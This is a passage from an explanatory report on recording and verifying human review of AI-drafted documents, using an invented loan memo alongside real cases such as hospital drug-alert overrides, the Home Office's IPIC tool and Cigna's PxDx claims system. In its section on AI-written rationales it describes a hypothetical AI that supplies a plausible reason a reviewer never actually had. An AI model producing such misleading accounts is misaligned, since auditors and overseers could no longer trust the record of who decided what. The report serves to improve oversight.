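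The hash can't replace the draft, because it can confirm that a file is the one the reviewer saw but can't be used to recover a lost memo. Shahid and colleagues' sample override records the location and new wording of each change, but not the old wording. An outsider with only that record would learn that a paragraph now expresses sympathy with a frustrated customer, but not what it said before. Shahid and colleagues also recommend preserving the original, and a lender that adopts their list should treat this as compulsory.

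The `intent_preserved` flag is true for a refining override and false for a substituting one. Shahid and colleagues introduced it because the two kinds of override otherwise have records with the same structure. They argue that the distinction also helps identify the problem. If reviewers keep refining an AI's drafts, the AI is reaching the right decisions but presenting them badly, and a better template may help. If reviewers keep substituting their own conclusions, the AI is getting decisions wrong, perhaps because a policy is ambiguous or the system lacks information.

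In one of their invented examples, a junior lawyer approves an AI-assisted contract review that leaves a client's liability cap at twelve months' fees. A partner knows that this client always gets different terms, raises the cap to twenty-four months' fees and sets the flag to false. The edit is small, but the firm can find it later by searching for every case in which someone replaced a decision.

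The flag is optional, and because CHAP doesn't define its meaning, two reviewers could label the same edit differently. Suppose a credit reviewer keeps "approve" but adds a condition that the owner must personally guarantee the loan. One reviewer might call this a refinement, since the answer is still yes. The owner would probably disagree, because they may now lose a house if the business fails. The lender needs a written rule, and a sensible one would count any change to the outcome, the amount or the conditions as substituting.

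Software can check part of this. If the recommendation changes from "approve" to "decline" and the flag is still "true", the system can reject the entry and ask the reviewer to look again. It can't check much beyond that. Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP doesn't protect against a person who approves an AI's work without reading it, and they worry that badly designed forms could encourage mechanical approval. CHAP's optional signatures and linked hashes make later tampering easier to detect, but they don't show whether the review was careful.

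### Code review

Code review has long given programmers this kind of record. A developer submits a proposed change to colleagues. The review software displays the diff, and the colleagues comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve. A project can require at least one approval before anyone merges the change into the main version of the program. If a reviewer asks for a correction, the developer submits a new version and the software shows how it differs from the previous one.

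The record is good because reviewers have to write a comment to get anything fixed, so nobody has to write up the review afterwards. An outsider can trace a comment to the line it concerned, then check the next version to see whether the comment made any difference. This comes closer to showing that the reviewer challenged the AI's analysis than an approval alone does.

A lender could treat the credit memo in the same way. The reviewer would attach the comment "These accounts predate the acquisition" to the £480,000 figure, and the memo could not go forward until someone had corrected the figure or answered the comment. A later reader would see the doubt, the correction and the approval in order, as well as comments that changed nothing because the AI turned out to be right. An email thread can contain the same exchange, but the lender can send the loan decision even if nobody replies.

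But code review captures only what the process requires. Shahid and colleagues imagine a company with sixty engineers, where an AI tool comments on every proposed change and the engineers may ignore the comments. The security team asks whether anyone has ever dismissed a comment that flagged a real security problem. The company can't answer, because dismissing a comment leaves no trace. Shahid and colleagues propose recording each dismissal as its own entry, with a category such as "false positive" and a sentence of explanation. In a companion example, also invented, a lone developer who records overrides this way finds after two months that 22 of 31 false alarms come from a single pattern that the tool keeps misreading.

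At Google, code reviewers now mostly review code generated by AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which developers then reviewed, up from 25% in October 2024. At its AI lab, Google DeepMind, AI completed 91.3% of code changes by September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026).

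Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved". According to Huxiu, only 11.9% of proposed code changes were fully autonomous, which Google DeepMind defined as taking fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The rest needed people to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts by hand.

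The 88.1% figure measures how much people steered the AI while it worked, not the share of changes that somebody reviewed. By this count, a change is fully autonomous if an engineer gives one instruction and then spends an hour checking the result, but not if the engineer gives ten instructions and merges the result unread. An audit trail for a credit memo should likewise keep the instructions to the AI separate from the review of what it produced. In the redrafting example, the instruction to use newer accounts was a challenge because the reviewer had read the first memo and found it wrong. An instruction to make the memo shorter would also count as a round, even though it wouldn't challenge anything in the memo.

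### The size of an edit

Once a system computes diffs, it is tempting to use their size as a measure of how hard the reviewer worked. A common measure is the percentage of words changed:

Percentage changed = 100 × (words replaced, added or removed) ÷ (words in the AI draft)

For the loan memo, this gives 100 × 12 ÷ 1,200, or 1%.

Draft One has an optional setting that lets a department require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before they submit or copy a report. The department can instead have the software display a warning but still let the report through. Under Axon's rules, removing or moving words counts as a change, and so does the text that replaces a bracketed placeholder. Deleting the placeholder itself doesn't count, nor does removing the obvious errors that some departments have the software insert on purpose.

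If the lender applied the 10% minimum to its credit memos, the reviewer would need to change 120 words. The table applies it to four invented edits of the same 1,200-word memo:

| Edit | Words changed | Percentage | Meets the 10% minimum | Changes the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the cash figure and everything that follows from it | 12 | 1% | No | Yes |
| Add "not" to "the lender should approve" | 1 | 0.08% | No | Yes |
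| Move a 120-word paragraph from the start to the end | 120 | 10% | Yes | No |
| Replace 150 words of description with synonyms | 150 | 12.5% | Yes | No |

The minimum is wrong in all four cases, because it would hold back the two edits that reverse the decision and release the two that don't change it.

The percentage also depends on how the software counts changes. If it treats a replaced word as one deletion and one insertion, the loan correction doubles to 24 changes, or 2%. A moved paragraph counts as 120 deletions and 120 insertions, or 20%. When a lender compares percentages from two systems, or from the same system before and after an update, any difference may come from the counting rules. The record should therefore include the counting rule with the percentage.

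Requiring a minimum amount of editing makes more sense for police reports than for credit memos. Draft One works from what people said, so it can't include what the officer saw unless someone described it aloud or the officer added it before the draft. An officer who changes nothing may well have left something out. In a 400-word report, a 10% minimum requires only 40 changed words, which a description of the scene would easily supply. A credit memo should already contain everything relevant when it reaches the reviewer, and if the AI has drafted it well, the reviewer should not change anything.

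Even for the police, the minimum encourages officers to make changes just to meet it. An officer with a complete and accurate draft still has to alter it, and moving a paragraph is the quickest way. Such changes waste time and damage the record. In the loan case, the reviewer would have to change another 108 words before the system released a correct refusal. The 12 words that mattered would then make up a tenth of the diff, and an outsider would have to find them among the padding.

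The percentage has some use as a rough signal across many cases. If reviewers at the lender changed 8% of the average memo in January and 1% in June, someone should find out why. The AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which, or to draw any conclusion about a single loan.

For a single case, recording which parts of the document changed is more informative. This is easier if the AI fills in separate fields for the important facts as well as writing prose. The invented lender could have fields for cash, debt payments, cover ratio, minimum ratio and recommendation. When the reviewer replaces £480,000 with £330,000, the system recalculates the ratio as 1.1 and warns that "approve" no longer fits the lender's minimum. The reviewer then changes the recommendation to "decline". The diff contains two changes by the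 reviewer and one calculation by the system. Rewording of the prose can go in a separate list.

A reviewer may add a warning in the prose that matters more than any of the figures, such as a note that the business depends on one customer whose contract is about to end. A system that compared only the five fields would treat that as rewording. The lender could let the reviewer mark a passage as important, or have software pick out new sentences that mention a risk, though such software will miss some. When the fields do capture a change, they save the reviewer a good deal of form-filling. The system needs only the reviewer's reason for changing the cash figure, rather than an explanation for each of the twelve words, because the new ratio and the refusal both follow from that figure.

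## Recording why the reviewer changed it

In the hypothetical loan case, the diff shows the 12 words the reviewer replaced but not the acquisition that led to the change. An outsider needs the reviewer's rationale to learn about the acquisition. A rationale is the reason a reviewer records for a change, a rejection or an approval.

A useful rationale for the loan might be: "The £480,000 cash figure comes from the accounts before the acquisition. The accounts after it show £330,000. Cover is therefore 1.1, below our minimum of 1.25, so I changed the recommendation to decline." A rationale that said only "Corrected following review" would be useless.

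Anyone with both sets of accounts could check the useful version and might find it wrong. Nobody could show that "Corrected following review" was false, because it fits any edit to any memo. "Changed cash from £480,000 to £330,000" is hardly better, because it only repeats the diff.

Even a good rationale can't prove the reviewer's motive. An outsider can confirm that the £480,000 figure was out of date, so the correction was right. But a reviewer who disliked the borrower might have searched the accounts for a reason to refuse and written the same words. The lender could still defend the refusal on the figures. Evidence of bias would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the reviewer treated similar applicants.

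### Five ways to record a reason

The useful rationale is 32 words long, so it takes 48 seconds to type at 40 words a minute and about 13 seconds to say aloud at 150. The other times in this table are rough estimates for a reviewer who already has both sets of accounts open.

| Form | Time | In the invented loan case | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from a fixed list | 5 seconds | "Out-of-date source" | Which figure, and how the reviewer knew |
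| Link to the contradicting source | 10 seconds | The page of the newer accounts that shows £330,000 | Why the newer accounts are the right ones |
| Spoken note | 13 seconds | The 32 words, as a recording | Text that someone can search |
| Comment on the changed passage | 15 seconds | "Predates the acquisition; later accounts show £330,000", attached to the old figure | The accounts themselves |
| Free text | 48 seconds | The 32 words, typed | A label that makes similar cases easy to count |

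A comment can be as short as "predates the acquisition" because its position shows which figure the reviewer means. A link is the best evidence of the five, provided it opens the saved copy of the accounts, because the outsider can look at the figure without taking the reviewer's word for it. Spoken notes are quick, but transcription software can confuse "thirteen" with "thirty", so the lender should keep the recording with the transcript.

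The lender could reasonably ask reviewers for a code, a comment and a link, which together take about 30 seconds and add 4% to a twelve-minute review. The code and the comment would fit the tags and rationale fields in the override record that Shahid and colleagues propose.

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, suggest a way to collect reasons without a separate form. In their design, AI agents propose labels for equipment data and give arguments for and against each label, with a source for every argument. A reviewer can accept, reject or modify an argument, or add a new one. The software then recalculates the labels' scores and selects the label with the highest. Rejected arguments no longer count towards the score but stay in the record, which also keeps the original text of modified arguments.

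At the invented lender, the reviewer would reject the argument "cover of 1.6 exceeds the minimum" and add one that cites the newer accounts. The record would then contain both the mistake and the evidence against it. If the reviewer only rejected the argument, nobody would learn why. Letting the score determine the outcome is also risky. In the software that Akhtar and Freeman describe, every argument a reviewer adds starts with a score of 0.85 out of 1, however good it is. A reviewer who disagrees with the result has to keep editing arguments until it changes, and might write reasons to fit a decision already made. A lender that borrows the idea should let the reviewer choose the outcome directly.

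### What doctors write when they override a drug alert

Hospitals have long asked for reasons like these. When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact badly with another, the prescribing software displays an alert. The doctor can override it, usually after choosing a reason from a menu. Many overrides are sensible, because the software also warns about interactions that don't matter for that patient. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, note that rising override rates have led to doubts about both the software and patient safety.

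Reviewers often record no useful reason for an override. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where staff could choose from eleven options. They selected no reason for 37.7% of the overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, so in about four in five cases an outsider would learn only that someone had overridden the alert.

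Free text didn't fix the record. Staff at the two hospitals typed something in 13,461 cases, fewer than one in 200, and 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the intelligible entries, such as "as order by consultant dr." and "allowed by doctor", attributed the decision to somebody else without explaining it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, found that prescribers were similarly reluctant to type. They chose "other" 98 times but wrote an explanation only 18 times.

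The primary care researchers also compared the overrides with patients' records. They judged 158 of the 496 (32%) inappropriate because the drugs put patients at risk of harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The most common reason for overriding was "will monitor as recommended", which prescribers chose 218 times. In 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed that only 43 (35.5%) did so. These rates may be worse than average because the study concentrated on the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. But *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* also found that "will monitor" was the most common reason, at 33%, in a hospital where physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts.

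A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe, whereas a credit reviewer's whole task is to examine the memo, so the hospital percentages don't predict what lenders would get. The lessons from the faults in the hospitals' menus apply more readily. "Physician approved override" was a bad option because it describes the act of overriding, so staff could truthfully choose it every time. A lender's codes should describe what was wrong with the draft, for example "out-of-date source", "missing fact", "policy misapplied" or "conclusion doesn't follow".

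The lender should accept "other" only with an explanation. Software can reject "CCCC", but it will accept "as discussed", and finding such stock phrases requires comparing many files. If a reviewer gives a promise as the reason, such as "will confirm the figure with the borrower", the system should turn it into a task with a date and an owner so that the lender can see whether anyone did it.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

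A doctor who follows a drug alert and cancels the prescription doesn't have to explain why, and many tools for reviewing AI output likewise require no reason when the reviewer accepts it. At the invented lender, approving the memo unchanged might take one click, while correcting it takes the edits plus 30 seconds to give the reason. The extra work wouldn't deter a reviewer who had found a £150,000 error, but it might deter one who had only a vague doubt at the end of a long day.

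The UK Home Office has been criticised over Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should act on next. Eastern Eye (2024) describes IPIC as AI-based, but the department says the tool applies business rules and was not trained on data. Officials click accept or reject for each recommendation. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to the training manuals, they had to explain a rejection in writing but could accept a recommendation without explanation. Privacy International, a campaign group, adds that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It asks what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from choosing the easier option.

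The department's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a freedom of information dispute about the tool. The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. An official who accepts a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system to carry it out. The department also said that IPIC only helps to prioritise cases and never recommends whether to grant or refuse an application. The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, and it ruled that the department could. It wasn't deciding how carefully officials reviewed the recommendations.

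The reply fairly answers the charge that officials have no real choice. The separate step in the casework system also means that accepting a recommendation takes more effort than a single click suggests, and it gives the official another chance to notice a mistake. But it doesn't help anyone who later wants to know why an official agreed. In Privacy International's announcement of a complaint to a regulator, an organisation whose clients had been subject to the tool says officials sometimes accepted recommendations "without any reasons given". The Home Office checks a random sample of data from the tool's rules every year, but that tests the tool and not the officials. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the systems the UK is trialling or using.

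The obvious remedy is to ask reviewers for reasons when they agree too. For a reviewer with forty memos a day, 30 seconds on each comes to 20 minutes. Asking about a random 10% of approvals would cut this to two minutes and still give the organisation some evidence about approvals. But giving reasons would then add an average of three seconds to agreeing and 30 to disagreeing, so agreeing would still be much easier. For decisions that need a full record, such as the invented loan, the lender should ask every time.

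The wording of the question also matters. A reviewer asked "Why do you agree?" may just answer "The analysis is correct", which is the lending version of "physician approved override". The lender could instead ask all reviewers, whatever their decision, which figure mattered most and which source they checked it against. A reviewer who had approved the £400,000 loan would have had to name the old accounts, and an outsider could have spotted the mistake from the answer.

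Making disagreement harder may make sense in some workflows, because people also reject correct AI advice, as the US Military Academy comparison showed. An organisation whose reviewers mostly spoil good drafts might want them to pause before making a change. It would need to know whether its reviewers more often reject correct advice or accept wrong advice, and it can't find that out if it records reasons only for overrides.

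### Whether giving reasons improves the checking

Rationales might make reviewers more careful, as well as helping outsiders. In a related 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people working with an automated aid showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect from money. In five experiments, participants answered questions with access to AI advice that was usually wrong. When the researchers paid them for accuracy, they asked for advice less often, overrode it more often and gave more correct answers. But access to the AI almost eliminated their willingness to suspend judgement, and payment restored only a little of it.

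Participants in these studies had something at stake, but a rationale field doesn't give reviewers a stake if nobody reads their answers. The field seems more likely to improve checking if reviewers know that a manager reads some of the answers and asks about them.

Another line of research tests questions that make people think before they accept an AI's output. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found that AI explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in a diabetes prediction task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found more mixed results. Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some containing errors. Those prompted about the AI's assumptions judged the output more accurately, but the advantage was not uniform, and few of the differences in over-reliance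 between groups were statistically significant.

On this evidence, asking reviewers a specific question sometimes improves their checking, but a lender shouldn't rely on it. Experiments also can't show what happens once a reviewer has filled in the same form five hundred times. The hospitals, which had asked for reasons millions of times, received entries such as "CCCC". The more dependable benefit of a rationale is that it provides evidence later.

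The finding about suspended judgement suggests that a review form should offer a third option, because a form with only "approve" and "change" pushes an unsure reviewer towards one of them. A reviewer in the loan case who found two sets of accounts and couldn't work out which was current should be able to record that and pass the memo to someone who can find out. Shahid and colleagues give this kind of abstention its own entry, so that nobody later mistakes it for a missing response.

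### Rationales written by an AI

An AI system could write both the memo and the rationale. In the loan case, it would have the draft, the signed version and both sets of accounts, which is enough to produce the useful 32-word rationale almost word for word. The reviewer could read it in about eight seconds instead of spending 48 seconds typing, which would save nearly half an hour over forty rationales.

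But the AI would write something just as convincing if the reviewer had no good reason. Suppose a colleague mentions that the borrower is difficult to deal with, and the reviewer changes "approve" to "decline" without opening the accounts. When asked to explain the change, the AI searches the file, finds the out-of-date cash figure and gives it as the reason. The reviewer clicks "confirm". The refusal happens to be right, but the file now records a careful challenge that the reviewer never made.

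Having the reviewer confirm the text doesn't solve this, because the reviewer is again signing off an AI draft and is just as prone to automation bias. Reviewers may also prefer the AI's safe wording to their own if they expect a borrower's lawyer to read the file.

*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (2025) describes a system in which a language model decides whether to allow requests for data, and evaluates whether the model's rationales are clear and useful for audit. Clarity is a reasonable thing to test when an AI explains its own decision, but when a person made the decision, a clear rationale can still fail to give that person's reasons.

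Akhtar and Freeman's way of using an AI to write explanations is safer. Their "finalizer" starts only after the reviewer has finished accepting, rejecting and editing arguments, and it does not affect the outcome. An auditor can recalculate the outcome from the stored arguments without running an AI model again. If the explanation is wrong, the record of what the reviewer did can still be used to correct it.

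A lender can follow the same order. The reviewer first gives the reason in their own words, even if they type only "old accounts, before acquisition", which takes about eight seconds. The AI then turns the note into a full sentence, suggests a code and finds the page in the accounts. The system keeps the original note beside the AI's version and labels who wrote each. If the reviewer leaves the note blank, the AI can prompt them with "Why did you replace £480,000?", but it should not suggest an answer, since a reviewer in a hurry would probably accept it.

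## Showing that a reviewer who changed nothing still checked

When a reviewer approves an AI's draft unchanged, an outsider has no edits to examine. Suppose the AI in the invented loan case had used the newer accounts, calculated a ratio of 1.1 and recommended refusal. A reviewer who spent twelve minutes tracing the figures would have found nothing to correct, and the signed memo would look the same as if the reviewer had never read it. As AI drafts improve, more reviews will end without edits.

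A written reason helps, but a reviewer can write "checked against the accounts" without opening them. The lender therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend only on the reviewer's word.

### How often professionals approve flawed drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers looked at whether the doctors removed the errors before sending the replies, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

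These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 doctors and four errors, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. Doctors in ordinary practice seem to rewrite AI drafts a lot. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started 529 of them from the AI's draft and kept more than 10% of its text in 227, about a quarter of all the messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

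Still, the Dutch figures measure how much text the clinicians kept, not how many errors they caught. A doctor can add a sympathetic opening to a draft and still leave a wrong dose uncorrected. The review covers studies from 2023 to 2025, and drafts from newer models may well need less editing.

### Traces of attention

Software can log when a reviewer opens a memo, which pages they view, which sources they open and when they sign. The logging takes none of the reviewer's time and produces a record even if they write nothing down.

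Timing records became evidence against reviewers at Cigna, a US health insurer. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks the treatment on a bill and the patient's diagnosis against Cigna's list. If they don't match it, a company doctor signs off the refusal to pay. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases.

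Cigna disputes this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple code matching for about 50 low-cost procedures, with no AI involved. It says the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles and that doctors review the mismatches. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They say doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

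The number of refusals limits how long each review could have taken, even without the disputed average. The scorecard that ProPublica saw lists 121,000 refusals by one doctor in January and February 2022. If that doctor had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have had an average of 9.5 seconds per claim. That might be long enough to compare two codes, but not to read a patient's file.

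The dispute is therefore also about what kind of review Cigna owed its customers. Patients sued in 2023, arguing that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), let part of the case proceed. Assuming the patients' allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, the judge reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim couldn't even oversee the software. The judge also rejected the idea that software could make the decision as long as a medical director "pushes the button".

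Another automatic record helped Cigna. One of its medical officers declared that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter listing the codes and the policy applied. Three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter and offered no evidence to contradict the officer, so the judge concluded that PxDx had not handled their claims and that they could not sue over its use.

No court had ruled on the facts by August 2026. Two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run from October 2026 to March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

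Every check takes some minimum time, so a very short time between opening and signing can disprove a claim of review. At 240 words a minute, the hypothetical 1,200-word memo takes five minutes to read. If the log shows that the reviewer first opened it at 10:02 and signed 40 seconds later, they cannot have read all of it. A fast reader might finish in two and a half minutes, so a lender that wants to flag suspicious approvals should set the threshold below that.

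A long review time proves much less, because the log would look the same whether the reviewer checked carefully or took a phone call with the memo open on the screen. Pausing the clock when nobody scrolls or types removes some of the idle minutes, but it also removes minutes the reviewer spent reading a printed set of accounts.

A short recorded review time can be misleading. A reviewer might read thirty memos in the morning and approve them all in one minute after lunch. If the clock starts when the reviewer opens the approval screen, the log will show two seconds per memo. The system should therefore record the total time the reviewer had each memo open, including earlier readings, and keep these times separate, because an average hides which memos got attention.

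Records of which sources the reviewer opened are more useful. If a reviewer says they traced the cash figure but the record shows they never opened any accounts, the lender can ask about the contradiction. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the reviewer having used a paper copy. If the reviewer opened both sets of accounts, they at least had the chance to notice the acquisition.

The lender should also check that its reviewers can open the sources. According to Axon's guide to Draft One, its police reporting software, a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't watch the video until an administrator allows it. An officer with that role could compare the draft with the transcript but couldn't check the transcript against the video.

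Reviewers who know they will be judged by these figures can inflate them by leaving files open and clicking on every source. Close tracking is also a form of staff monitoring, which has legal limits. The lender does best to use the traces to rule out impossible reviews and decide which approvals to ask about, rather than to rank reviewers by time spent.

### A judgement recorded before the AI's answer

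A reviewer who writes down a conclusion before seeing the AI's can't have copied it. *DocuEval* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals and academic papers. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before the tool displays the AI's. It then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, reviewers can see the AI's justification, the passages it relied on and the relevant guideline. They can flag faulty reasoning and explain what is wrong with it, and the tool logs both the flag and the explanation.

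At the invented lender, the reviewer would first receive the application and the accounts without the memo. They would enter a cover ratio and a provisional decision, say "1.1, decline". The system would save this entry with a timestamp before revealing the memo. If the memo also gave 1.1 and "decline", the reviewer could sign it unchanged, and the file would contain an independent calculation that supports it. If the memo gave 1.6 and "approve", the reviewer would see the conflict before anyone signed.

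The reviewer should have to enter the number as well as the decision. If the AI recommends approving 80% of applications, a reviewer who always types "approve" to unlock the memo will match the AI's decision 80% of the time, but it is much harder to match a ratio of 1.1 by guessing.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate their tool on a simulated review of one research paper, but don't test whether it makes reviewers less deferential. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the general idea in an experiment with 199 participants, using three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. In one of them, participants made their own decision before seeing the advice. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than displaying the AI's explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

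In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion. They found the AI less useful, although the extra step did not slow them down. Committing to an answer seems to make people hold on to it, so they follow less bad advice but also less good advice. A lender that loses far more from a bad loan than from a needless refusal might accept this, but a hospital using a tool that is usually better than its doctors might not.

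People who first answer on their own may still abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had first answered correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer in 17 of 48 cases. The researchers could count these switches because they had both answers. A live system should also keep the first answer when a reviewer changes it, and ask why, because an approval that follows a switch would otherwise look like simple agreement.

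Time may be a bigger obstacle for documents than it was for X-rays. The radiologists had to look at the image anyway, but a credit reviewer who normally starts from the memo would have to find the figures in the accounts. If this added five minutes to a twelve-minute review, the reviewer could handle 28 memos in eight hours instead of 40. The lender could limit the extra step to large loans or to a random share of applications. It should ask only for the ratio and the decision, because a reviewer who had to write a full memo first would save no time by using the AI.

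### Questions about particular facts

Many systems ask for one general statement at the end. Draft One's default text, for example, has the officer acknowledge that they reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and found it accurate. The log keeps the full statement, so a court can see exactly what the officer signed, but the same words appear under every report.

The lender could replace the general statement with questions about the facts on which the decision depends. In the loan case, these might be:

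- What is the date of the latest accounts on file?
- Has the business bought or sold anything since the accounts used in the memo?
- On which page did you find the cash figure?

Wrong answers to these questions can be detected, so a right answer is some evidence that the reviewer checked. The best questions have answers that aren't in the memo. A reviewer can tick "Do you confirm that cash is £480,000?" without checking, and can answer "Enter the cash figure" by copying it from the memo. To give the date of the latest accounts, the reviewer has to look at the file.

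The second question would probably have exposed the error in the loan case, but the third would not, because the £480,000 appears in the older accounts. The lender has to choose questions by thinking about how a memo could be wrong even when every figure in it has a source. Past overrides can supply ideas, so if reviewers keep recording "out-of-date source", the form should ask about dates.

Draft One has a limited version of this. The software won't accept a report until the officer has dealt with each bracketed gap. The brackets direct the officer to particular facts that the AI left out, but not to confidently worded errors.

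The evidence that questions improve checking is mixed, as the experiment with prompts about an AI's assumptions showed. Reviewers may also check little beyond what the form asks about. A memo could describe the accounts correctly but omit that the business depends on one customer. Varying the questions from memo to memo helps a little and makes the answers harder to memorize, but a reviewer could still ask another AI system for them. Three questions at 20 seconds each add a minute to the review, so the lender can include them for every large loan, but a list of thirty would take too long.

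### Absurd errors and plausible ones

A seeded error is a mistake that someone puts in material under review to see whether the reviewer catches it. Unlike the other methods, it tests whether the reviewer would have changed a draft that needed changing.

Draft One has an optional setting that adds obvious errors throughout a report. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a suspect whose fate depends on rock-paper-scissors. The errors appear once the officer inserts the draft into the report, and the officer must remove them all before submitting or copying it.

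Deleting the sentence about squirrels shows that an officer read it, or at least noticed the word "squirrels", but not that they compared anything with the video. Because officers can't submit a report until they remove the error, a submitted report doesn't show whether the officer spotted the sentence at once or only looked for it after a failed attempt to submit. The log entries that Axon lists don't include the removal of an error or a failed attempt. Recording the first failed attempt would make the setting a better test, because an officer who hadn't read the report would be much more likely to have one.

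Whether a reviewer catches an error depends both on how detectable it is and on the reviewer's ability to recognise it, as Gaube and colleagues point out. Four errors that a lender could seed in the invented loan memo require very different amounts of work:

| Seeded error | What the reviewer has to do to catch it |
|---|---|
| "The board will settle the application by arm-wrestling" | Read the sentence |
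| A cover ratio of 1.9 beside cash of £480,000 and payments of £300,000 | Divide one figure by the other |
| Cash of £840,000 and a ratio of 2.8, where the accounts show £480,000 | Open the accounts |
| Cash of £480,000 from accounts that predate an acquisition | Find out about the acquisition and realise that it matters |

A reviewer can catch the absurd sentence just by reading, but needs judgement to catch the stale figure. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues suggested that people catch garbled digits far more often than errors that take knowledge of the subject to spot. A lender that seeded only garbled digits could report a high catch rate while its reviewers missed most of the mistakes that lead to bad loans. Lenders should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

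Airports have long used plausible seeded errors. In threat image projection, software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as though the threat were real, and then learns that the image was artificial. If the screener misses it, a message appears. Screeners therefore see threats more often than they would in real luggage, and their employers can measure how many they find.

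In the mystery shopping that the ICO lists as an option, the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information if they disagree with the AI. This is presumably to see whether they stick to a sound objection, but a reviewer who always agrees would never trigger the test. To learn whether a reviewer checked a memo they approved unchanged, a lender has to put an error in it before the reviewer forms a view.

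Some test memos should contain no seeded error, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. The lender needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct memos they spoil.

### What a catch rate is worth

Suppose the invented lender seeds 60 memos with stale figures and its reviewers catch 45. The catch rate is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. Because 60 is a small sample, the rate for all such errors could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the range for a proportion, uses this formula:

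Range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the catch rate of 0.75, n is the 60 memos, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.782 ± 0.114) ÷ 1.064, or about 63% to 84%. The lender can fairly say that its reviewers catch most errors of this kind, but not that they catch at least 70% or that they have improved since a previous test in which they caught 42.

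The figures for individual reviewers are far less precise. If ten people shared the 60 memos equally, a reviewer who caught four of their six scored 67%, but the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 90%, so that person could be one of the best reviewers or one of the worst. For airport screeners, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) similarly recommended, in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, pooling results until there are enough for a statistical analysis and allowing for how difficult each image is. An airport can project images all day, but each test memo takes a lender's reviewer twelve minutes, so 60 tests take twelve hours. Narrowing the range to about five points either side of 75% would take nearly 290 tests, or 58 hours.

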